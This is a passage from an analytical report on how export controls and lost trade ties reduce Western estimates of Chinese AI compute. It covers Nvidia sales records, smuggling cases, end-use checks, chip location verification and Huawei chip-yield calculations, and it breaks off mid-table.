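# How lost commercial ties with China affect Western knowledge of Chinese AI

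## What outsiders want to know about Chinese AI, and which ties have been cut

Companies in China build some of the world's most capable AI models, and people outside the country have learned a good deal about them through trade. American firms sold Chinese developers chips for training their models. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made chips to Chinese designs, and American and Dutch toolmakers equipped Chinese factories. Data centers in Singapore and Malaysia rented out computing power, and Western laboratories employed Chinese engineers. Sellers, officials and journalists could use the resulting records and contacts to work out things that the Chinese companies had never published. Washington and Beijing have cut many of these ties since October 2022, and two more ended in a single week of November 2026.

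### What outsiders try to estimate

Outsiders mostly want to know how much computing power China has, how capable its models are, and how its developers handle safety.

Computing power, or compute, matters to forecasters because it limits how large a model a developer can train and how many users it can serve. Western chipmakers want to know how much compute China has so they can judge how much of the Chinese market they could lose to Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. Governments use this information to judge whether restrictions on chip sales work, and it has influenced major decisions. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let the American company Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had approved for export there. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, attributes the decision partly to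 a belief that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. McGuire compared public data on the two companies' chips and estimates of their production capacity, and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. If he is right, a mistaken estimate of Chinese compute helped change American policy.

Outsiders usually summarize Chinese AI capabilities by the capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a given performance and a Chinese model matching it. Gregory Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, judged the models that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025 to be level with the best American ones of the previous summer, which implies a lag of roughly half a year. Western developers watch the lag to see how long a lead lasts before a cheaper rival arrives. Governments want to know when Chinese actors will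 have capabilities useful to an army or a hacker, and forecasters want to know whether the lag is growing.

Safety practices cover what a developer tests for before it releases a model, which safeguards it adds, and what it does when a test goes badly. A government that fears an accident, or wants an agreement with Beijing on AI risks, needs to know about these practices, as does a Western company that builds a product on a Chinese model. Forecasters need the same information to judge how a developer would behave with a rival close behind. Trade reveals little of it. A supplier that sells ten thousand chips can roughly estimate the buyer's compute from the invoice but learns nothing about how the buyer tests its models.

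### Chips and H100-equivalents

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs the many multiplications needed to train and run an AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and TSMC manufactures them. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200. Its newer Blackwell generation is faster, but the US government has not allowed Chinese buyers to purchase it. Huawei sells a rival line called Ascend, but the research group Epoch AI found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek, all among China's top developers, still relied primarily on Nvidia. Nvidia's order records therefore covered a large part of Chinese AI.

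Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing performance. In early 2025, according to Allen, the semiconductor consulting firm SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 chips of an older generation. An H800 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic as fast as an H100, though its connections to other chips are slower. The H20 is about six times less powerful than the H200, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, so the 30,000 H20s equal about 5,000 H100s. Together, the 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s come to about 25,000 H100-equivalents. Fortune (2025) put Huawei's Ascend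 chips about 20% behind the H100, which would make each one 0.8 of an H100-equivalent.

The unit doesn't account for the speed of the links between chips or the software that runs on them. Slow links hamper training when thousands of chips work on one model, and a chip's usefulness depends on its software. In April 2025 Allen reported that many Ascend chips bought by Chinese firms were underused because they lacked compatible software.

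### Visibility

Visibility is how accurately, how soon and with what margin of error an outsider can estimate a fact about Chinese AI. An estimate can be good on one of these measures and poor on another. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2,788,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) on H800s. The figure is exact and came out with the model, but outsiders can infer very little from it about how many chips the company owns, since 2,000 chips would finish that work in 58 days and 10,000 in 12. SemiAnalysis's much larger chip count relies on anonymous industry sources. Allen leaves open whether DeepSeek also used H100s, which US rules ban from China, and points out that the company would have a reason to hide it if it had.

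Confident estimates can also be wrong. American controls aimed to hold Chinese chipmakers at 14 or 16 nanometers (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. *Where the Chips Fall*, published by CSIS, the Washington think tank where Allen works, treats the phone as the most dramatic case of a broader tendency to underestimate China's ability to get around technical limits. Allen says SMIC had been producing 7-nanometer chips since July 2021.

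Sound estimates also go out of date. In June, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) put US companies' share of China's AI chip market at "exactly zero", which was consistent with Chinese companies having bought no H200s by mid-May. But in the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products in China.

### What the seller, the government and the public each learn

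Export controls are US rules that forbid certain sales to China or require a government license for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS, which can grant it, refuse it or grant it with conditions. BIS can later carry out an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that the buyer keeps and uses the product as declared.

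The supplier knows most, and knows it first, because it has the orders, the delivery dates and the questions that its customers' engineers send in. It also knows its own products better than any regulator does. When BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in 2022, officials assumed that the company would need years to develop a new chip for China, government sources told Allen. But Nvidia builds its chips so that it can modify them after manufacture to cope with defects. It blew fuses on A100s to slow the links between them, and so had a legal product, the A800, without designing a new chip.

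Export licensing lets a government require information from sellers. According to Tang and Tran, the H200 licenses of 2026 required sellers to identify downstream users and disclose anyone who might use the chips remotely, and the chips had to pass through a US testing laboratory on their way to China. A sale that needs no license produces no application, so BIS may well know less about unrestricted trade than about trade it controls. Tang and Tran doubt how much the paperwork proves once the chips have arrived, because buyers can redirect them and shell companies can hide who benefits.

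The public gets what is left, usually late, such as a revenue figure from an earnings call, a leak or an analyst's count. Occasionally a politician publishes the government's own records. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release license information for Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. Tencent accounted for 150,000 of the approvals, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) called the release "unusual". The newest approvals were almost six months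 old when Mast released them, and approval doesn't mean the chips reached a Chinese data center. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

The damage from losing a commercial tie depends on who wants the information and which government cut the tie. If Washington bans a chip, the seller keeps its old records but takes no new orders, BIS receives no applications, and the public no longer sees revenue from those sales. If Beijing blocks a chip that Washington has approved, the seller and BIS still know which customers wanted it and how many they wanted. This was the case with the H200 for much of 2026.

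### Four years of cuts

The U.S. began cutting commercial ties on October 7, 2022, when BIS added advanced AI chips to its control list. According to Converge Digest's summary of the announcement, BIS also extended its controls to some foreign-made chips and required licenses for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. The controls apply to ordinary companies as well as the army. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that China's strategy of military-civil fusion is meant to make the best commercial AI available to the armed forces, so a ban on military buyers alone would achieve little.

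Under BIS rules, a chip needed a license only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of links between chips. Nvidia's A800 and H800 stayed under the link-speed limit. Former officials told Allen that the administration understood this gap by December 2022, but BIS did not close it until October 2023. Nvidia designed another reduced-performance chip, the H20, to comply with US limits and, according to Brookings, sold hundreds of thousands of them in China.

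Washington next cut ties further up the supply chain. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. It also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, BIS's register of parties that exporters may not freely supply, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The memory restrictions had leaked nearly six months early, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. In January 2025 another rule allowed foundries such as TSMC to make advanced chips only for a list of approved customers. Allen told Congress that TSMC had by then made a strategically significant quantity of chips for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies.

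From 2025 on, Beijing did as much as Washington to cut commercial ties. In April the Commerce Department required a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed itself and promised licenses. But Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

Much the same happened with the H200. On January 13, 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such sales and began reviewing them case by case. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In mid-July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler disclosed that deliveries had begun in very small numbers, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin (*英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000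 H200s, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Most of the approved chips were still outside the mainland.

Brookings gives two reasons why Beijing would refuse chips that its own companies wanted. The H20 had shown that Washington could withdraw a chip as soon as Chinese developers had learned to use it well, and Beijing was willing to accept somewhat weaker models now in exchange for a strong domestic chip industry later. Tang and Tran add that tighter customer checks raise counterintelligence worries in the buyer's country and strengthen the case for relying on its own chips. Such checks would have made the H200 trade more informative to outsiders, but they may also have helped to keep it small.

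On November 15, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access, the use of chips over the internet in a data center that someone else owns. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips that they know will go to data centers, in any country, that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper products, the chip family that includes the H200, to China.

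Kress did not say why Nvidia had halted the sales or whether the halt was permanent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, describing a world in which "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Caixin judged management to be more cautious after the departure of Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales. Neither government has publicly ordered the halt, though both had spent four years making the business precarious.

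### The channels in December 2026

Outsiders can still test Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Contact between people has suffered more, as Western firms have closed laboratories in China and Beijing has limited some researchers' travel.

| Tie | What outsiders could learn from it | Who saw it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
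| Sales of US AI chips | How many chips of which type each customer ordered | The seller; BIS, from license applications; the public, from revenue figures and leaks | Nvidia has stopped licensed Hopper shipments; Beijing restricts H200 imports |
| Chip production for Chinese designers at foreign foundries | How many advanced chips a designer ordered | The foundry; US officials, when they investigate | Mostly closed for advanced AI chips since January 2025 |
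| Sales of chipmaking tools and memory | How many chips Chinese factories could make | Toolmakers and memory makers; licensing agencies; the public, through industry sources | Closed for the most advanced tools and memory; for other tools it depends on the buyer and the factory |
| Rental of chips in data centers abroad | How much compute a customer used, and when | The provider, which meters use for billing; BIS, where a license applies | Open below a size threshold; above it, chip exporters need a license |
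| Work with Chinese engineers, researchers and investors | Methods, plans and attitudes to safety | Colleagues, employers and fellow investors | Weaker |
| Use of Chinese models | What the models can do, and how they respond to dangerous requests | Anyone | Largely open; some in Washington want to exclude Chinese models from the US market |

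## Counting foreign chips in China: sales records, customer support and smuggling

Nvidia's order records are the best starting point for counting foreign AI chips in China, but estimating computing power from them takes several more steps.

### From an order book to a compute estimate

The calculation adds up a company's chips, model by model, and converts them into H100-equivalents:

*compute = the sum, over all chip models, of (chips shipped − chips retired + chips that arrived unrecorded) × H100-equivalents per chip*

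An imaginary Chinese internet company has bought 20,000 H800s, 60,000 H20s and 10,000 H200s from Nvidia, and has since scrapped 2,000 of the H800s. Nvidia's sales staff suspect it also got some H100s from resellers, possibly as many as 5,000. An H800, H100 or H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and an H20 as a sixth of one. The remaining H800s therefore contribute 18,000 H100-equivalents, and the H20s and H200s contribute 10,000 each, for a total of 38,000. The suspected H100s could raise that to as much as 43,000. The H20s are two-thirds of the chips the company ordered from Nvidia but only about a quarter of its compute, so a sales total that doesn't separate the models is of little use.

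Nvidia knows how many chips it shipped to China and how fast they are. It has to guess how many have been retired, though warranty claims may help, and it has no record of chips that reached China by other routes.

Even the shipment figures are less certain than they look. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro. Others use resellers, mostly small firms around the world supplied by a few large distributors. When customers buy through another company, Nvidia estimates the revenue from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Exporters also file shipment details electronically with the US government. BIS and customs officers can use these filings, but the government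 doesn't publish them.

People outside Nvidia usually estimate its chip sales from revenue and have to guess the price. In its last quarter before the halt, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products in China. At the end of October 2026, according to AsiaOne, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was roughly $38,000 per chip, server included, and Nvidia presumably charged less for the chip alone. If it charged between $25,000 and $38,000, it sold between 63,000 and 96,000 H200s. That range is consistent with several large internet companies having received about 10,000 each, and with a July report in The Information that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models.

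The revenue is much harder to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold all of them that quarter, it would have earned only $4,000 per chip. At $25,000 each, they would have cost $15 billion. Nvidia may not have booked the chips as sales while they awaited delivery, or the two people who gave the number may have been wrong. Reuters did not report who owned the chips. Chinese developers could not yet use them and may never receive them, so adding all 600,000 to China's compute would overstate it.

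### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

The public figures for Nvidia's market share conflict even more sharply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said in October 2025 that the company was "100% out of China". *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) quotes him putting the new share at 0%. In spring 2026 he again said Nvidia had "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*.

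The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China between January and June 2026, or 34% of the data-center market. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) puts Huawei's shipments at 572,000. Dividing either company's shipments by its share gives a total market of about 2 million chips in six months.

Much of the conflict comes from what each figure counts:

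| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | October 2025 and spring 2026 | Nvidia's direct sales to Chinese customers | Huang, as Tom's Hardware interprets the claim |
| No shipments | Quarter to April 26, 2026 | Data-center Hopper products shipped to China | Nvidia |
| 678,000 chips, 34% | January to June 2026 | Nvidia accelerators shipped in China, of unspecified models | IDC, as reported by TechNode |
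| $12.4 billion | Half-year to July 26, 2026 | All Nvidia products bought by direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong | Nvidia |
| $2.4 billion | Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Licensed Hopper data-center products sold to China | Reuters |

Huang's figure of zero was nearly accurate for the chips that Washington had licensed. Nvidia described its data-center chip sales to China as essentially nil in the quarter to October 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). It earned only about $60 million from H20s under the licenses it received that August. From February to April 2026, Nvidia shipped no Hopper chips to China, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. Huang was campaigning for looser export rules at the time and used the figure of zero to argue that the controls had lost America a large market.

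Chinese companies nevertheless remained large customers. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) puts revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong at $19.7 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, down from $25.0 billion the year before. Nvidia (2026) reported another $12.4 billion for the next six months. These totals cover everything the company sells, including graphics cards for games, and Nvidia assigns revenue by the location of the buyer's head office. Servers that a Chinese company buys for a data center in Malaysia therefore count as Chinese revenue, while chips that a Taiwanese manufacturer buys for servers it will deliver to Beijing count as Taiwanese. For these reasons, the totals can't be used to work out how many AI chips are in China.

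IDC's figure is more direct, but the firm did not say which products it had counted or whether they included the B200 and B300, two of the banned Blackwell chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The most obvious candidates are graphics cards weak enough to export legally but still able to run AI models. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards with a combined sticker price above $35 billion, or about $11,700 each. At that price, 678,000 cards would cost $7.9 billion, which is within the $12.4 billion that Chinese-headquartered customers spent. The same number of H200s at $25,000 each would cost $17 billion, more than those customers spent.

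Nvidia's graphics segment, which covers gaming and workstation cards, earned $15.0 billion worldwide in that half-year. For this explanation to hold, Chinese AI buyers would have to account for more than half of that, which seems too much. Perhaps the cards were cheaper, or Nvidia books some of them in its other segment. Some of the chips IDC counted may also have come through Taiwanese server makers or smugglers, and so never appeared in Nvidia's Chinese revenue.

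Different definitions could explain why Huang's and IDC's numbers differ so much, but nobody outside IDC can confirm this without its product list. IDC's count is the better guide to whether Chinese companies were still getting Nvidia hardware, while Huang's zero is mainly useful for tracking the licensed data-center trade.

To estimate computing power, knowing which Nvidia chips were sold matters more than knowing Nvidia's market share, and IDC's numbers don't break sales down by model. If all 678,000 chips were as slow as the H20, they would add 113,000 H100-equivalents. If all were H200s, they would add 678,000, and Blackwell chips would raise the total further. Huawei's 572,000 chips come to about 458,000 H100-equivalents, at the 0.8 per chip that Fortune's comparison implies. Huawei could therefore have supplied four times as much computing power as Nvidia, or only two-thirds as much,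 or even less if Nvidia's sales included Blackwell chips.

In 2026 the public got only patchy information from government licensing records, which might have helped with such problems. In its report for the quarter to April 26, Nvidia told investors that since February the government had licensed "small amounts" of H200s for specific Chinese customers. Records that Brian Mast later released show that the government had approved 879,000 chips by the end of May. Some of those approvals may have come after Nvidia wrote its report, and some were for AMD. Still, the total was close to the most that the rules allowed. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had estimated that a cap of half of US sales would permit about 890,000 chips, enough to increase China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected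 2026 level. An investor who relied on Nvidia's description would not have known that such a large increase was possible.

Nvidia's forecasts were no more reliable. Nvidia assumed no data-center compute revenue from China in its outlook for the quarter to October, then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there. Its new outlook again includes no licensed Hopper sales, but the company has now also stopped shipping. The forecast is therefore more likely to be right, and the public will lose the only revenue figure that showed sales of advanced chips to China separately. Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters is a poor substitute, especially if Chinese companies take delivery of millions of graphics cards.

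### What Nvidia learned from working with DeepSeek

Selling chips also put Nvidia's engineers in contact with the people who used them. The most detailed public account of this contact is a letter that John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), sent to the US commerce secretary on January 28, 2026. The committee had obtained Nvidia's internal records about DeepSeek.

According to the letter, Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently on H800s. Nvidia proposed packaging a DeepSeek model as a ready-to-run product for business customers, and its materials describe using DeepSeek's R1 to write some of the low-level code that runs on its chips. Nvidia said it worked with DeepSeek to improve its products and encourage more development on them, so it had a commercial interest in understanding how DeepSeek worked. Its engineers were probably among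 the first Americans to see how much DeepSeek could get out of restricted chips.

The passages in the letter reveal less than Moolenaar suggests. Nvidia's employees seem to have been passing on what they had read in DeepSeek's V3 technical report, published in December 2024. One passage is an internal Nvidia report that the V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train, which the abstract of the technical report had stated in nearly identical words. Another is a phrase about the "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributes the phrase to Nvidia, but DeepSeek used it in the technical report to describe its own work.

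They must have learned other things from the collaboration, such as which operations ran slowly and what DeepSeek planned to try next. But the letter quotes only a few phrases from the records, and none of them gives the number of chips DeepSeek owned or shows whether it had banned H100s. Those are the facts an outsider would most want for a compute estimate. A support engineer can help a customer speed up a training run without seeing the rest of its data centers.

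Moolenaar's main complaint is that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as a civilian company, and the Chinese armed forces later adopted its models. He concedes in the letter that Nvidia had little warning at the time. DeepSeek was on no US blacklist, and nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. Evidence of military use came later, from researchers. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published a study of Chinese military procurement records. Other researchers reported that military hospitals and mobilization offices were using DeepSeek's models, and IAPS refers to dozens of military tenders for tools built on them.

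A closer relationship might not have helped Nvidia foresee this. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a military hospital can run one without telling DeepSeek, let alone the company that supplied DeepSeek's chips. Moolenaar argues that sales to apparently civilian Chinese companies will inevitably break the rule against military use. One case cannot establish that, but it does show that a supplier can't reliably vouch for how a customer's product will be used once the customer makes it freely available.

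Nvidia answered in a press statement that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, and that it would make no sense for its military to depend on American technology. Huang had made a similar argument to CNN in July 2025, saying "we don't have to worry" about military use. Both statements address whether the Chinese military needs Nvidia's chips, but not how Nvidia would find out if the military were using them.

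### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are hardest to estimate because the people involved try to leave no record. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known attempt in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is more than twenty times the bottom, so quoting the median alone understates the uncertainty.

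Smugglers have the most to gain from the chips that Washington bans, which are also the fastest. In H100-equivalents, 140,000 smuggled H100s would match 840,000 legally imported H20s. An estimate of Chinese compute that leaves out smuggled chips could therefore be far too low, even if the legal sales figures were perfect.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. If the chips cost between $40,000 and $60,000 each, that is about 17,000 to 25,000 chips, or 70,000 to 100,000 a year at the same rate. This estimate is for a different year, but it falls well inside Grunewald and Fist's range. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely partly on what people in the trade were willing to tell outsiders.

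One of AsiaOne's sources put the black-market asking price of a Blackwell server in China at more than 20 million yuan at the end of October 2026. Together with the tripling of H200 prices, this suggests that supply was well short of demand. But prices alone don't show how many chips were getting through, because they rise when fewer chips arrive and also when more companies want them. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered China by indirect routes, without giving a number.

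Prosecutors can produce more exact figures because they can seize invoices and bank records. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The completed and attempted exports took place between October 2024 and May 2025, so the public learned of the last ones about seven months later. In February 2025, Singapore police charged three men with fraud over servers that officials valued at $390 million and that may have contained Nvidia chips.

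In 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. It alleges that servers worth about $510 million went there within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At $40,000 per chip, that would be nearly 13,000 chips, more than Grunewald and Fist's lowest estimate for the whole of 2024. The allegation is unproven, but if it is correct, estimates near the bottom of their range look too low, at least for 2025.

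Court cases set a minimum for the amount smuggled, but they can't show what fraction of the trade prosecutors have caught. A year may have more cases only because investigators worked harder.

Even a large, well-documented chip purchase can be hard to trace. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, and that American officials were examining whether it was helping Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had looked into the matter and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. Nvidia knew the buyer's name and the value of the orders, but investigators still had to establish where the chips were and who was using them. Chips moved to Shanghai belong in a count of chips in China, while chips that stay in a Malaysian data center and serve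 a Chinese customer over the internet belong in an estimate of rented compute.

US law gives chip companies some reason to ask such questions. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for what a reseller does with chips unless they know it plans to divert them. A company must inquire if a transaction looks suspicious, and it may not deliberately avoid information. But following every chip through every resale would be impractical, because the records belong to many companies in many countries. Sellers therefore tend to know most about their first buyer and less about each later one.

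### End-use checks

An end-use check is meant to find out what happened to chips after they were sold. Inspectors first review the export license, the buyer's statement of how it will use the chips, an inventory with serial numbers, and a plan of the server racks. They then visit the data center and compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with those in the records.

BIS knows from license applications and export filings how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer over time. But according to Avellar and Grunewald, it usually has no up-to-date list of which chips should be at the customer's site, because its general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs. Data centers that BIS has approved under its Validated End User program must keep such logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the requirement to others.

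They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and recommend saving them for risky exports. BIS is short of staff and works with outdated technology. They think the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the agency in fiscal year 2027 would still not be enough. Inspectors can also be fooled, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. A successful visit shows only that the sampled chips appeared to be in the right place on that day.

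BIS officials have no legal authority to enter a Chinese company's premises without the Chinese government's permission. In practice, they arrange visits through China's Ministry of Commerce, which can delay or refuse them. Beijing regards such inspections as a question of sovereignty, and it may also not want American officials inside the data centers of its leading AI companies.

Washington's main leverage is the threat to cut off supplies to the company it wants to check. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company onto its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would begin adding the company to the Entity List. The ministry soon became more cooperative, and in December BIS removed a number of Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing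 checks on them.

This leverage depends on trade. A company that hopes to buy more American chips has a reason to ask its government to let inspectors in, while one that has switched to Huawei has much less reason to. If Nvidia's halt lasts, BIS will have fewer new chips to track and will find it harder to check those already in China.

IAPS doubts that checks inside China could achieve much. Like Tang and Tran, it worries that buyers could redirect the chips, and it calls verification of end users and end uses "nearly impossible". Chinese cloud companies might not screen their own customers, and even a complete list of users would not show what each was computing. Avellar and Grunewald are more hopeful about inspections, but mainly as a way to confirm where chips are. An inspector who finds 10,000 H200s in a server hall can use that count to help estimate China's compute, but learns very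 little about whether the army is using the chips.

Video inspections would be cheaper, though Avellar and Grunewald consider them easier to fake. They also propose asking a customer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. A customer that still has the chips can comply, at some inconvenience, and the exporter can examine them without anyone visiting the site. They rate this method highly effective, but no government yet uses it to enforce export controls. In China, the authorities would probably also have to tolerate it.

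### What chip location verification could report

Location verification would get information from the chip itself. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that identifies the chip.

The method works because signals have a maximum speed, which is about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 800 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometers and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. The technique is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding one that has disappeared, though using several landmarks can narrow the search area.

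Avellar and Grunewald value the method because it can work almost in real time, costs relatively little and uses security features that AI chips already have. It could also improve compute estimates by helping to count scrapped and smuggled chips, which sales records don't show. A chip that stops responding may have been scrapped, and one that responds from near Shenzhen when its owner declared it in Malaysia may have been smuggled. With daily reports, an exporter could estimate how many of its chips were active in a region instead of relying on years of old orders.

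But chips can only respond once they are installed and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method reveals little during shipping and storage, so it would not have helped count H200s in boxes in a Hong Kong warehouse. Some operators also keep their machines offline for ordinary security reasons, and when a machine doesn't respond, there is no way to tell from that alone whether it is offline, broken or stolen. A location report also doesn't show who is using the chip or which model it is training.

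As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required export-controlled chips to include a location verification mechanism within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS when they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its authorized location. These requirements would have given the US government information about diverted chips that sellers do not currently have to collect.

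Beijing saw the proposal as a reason to distrust American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Beijing had other reasons to discourage H20 purchases, so the tracking proposals may not have changed the outcome. But they made it easier for officials to argue that a Chinese company shouldn't buy a chip that could send its location to the United States.

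## Estimating how many AI chips China makes

As China imports fewer chips, its compute depends more on what its own factories can make. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) forecasts American and Chinese compute in 2030, assuming Washington strictly enforces its limits on chip sales, smuggling and remote access. The United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese companies if China's chip production grew slowly, but only five times as much if it grew fast.

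Western companies' own records don't show how many AI chips China makes, because Huawei designs the Ascend chips, SMIC manufactures for it, and most of the customers are in China. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales largely from their earnings, and Amazon has disclosed volumes for one of its chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to combine outside analysts' estimates.

### From wafers to finished chips

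Those analysts mostly start from the factory. Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit onto a round silicon wafer and cut it into dies. They discard the dies that don't work and package the good ones with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs two dies and eight stacks. The calculation is:

*chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)*

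*good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield + good dies already in stock*

Packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. Memory supply also limits output. If Huawei has enough dies for a million chips but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 300,000, it can finish at most 300,000.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. SMIC uses the same production lines for phone processors and other companies' AI chips, so analysts also have to guess Huawei's share. Patel and colleagues think Huawei is also building its own factories.

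Epoch AI estimates that each of the 910C's dies is about 665 square millimeters, so roughly 80 fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer.

Yield is harder to estimate, and it depends heavily on die size. Defects occur roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. With *D* defects per square millimeter, the share of dies of area *A* without defects is *e^(−D × A)*. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those dies worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect density.

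About 18% of the 910C's dies would work. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and 35% of those would work. About 143 of them fit on a wafer, so each wafer would give 50 good dies, compared with 14 for the 910C. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC processed, but assumed the old die size, would underestimate the number of good dies by more than a factor of three.

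Errors in the other terms multiply too. Suppose SMIC spends 5,000 wafers a month on 910Cs, or 4.8 million dies a year before any losses. The yields and memory supplies below are invented:

| Case | Die yield | Packaging yield | HBM stacks | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Output |
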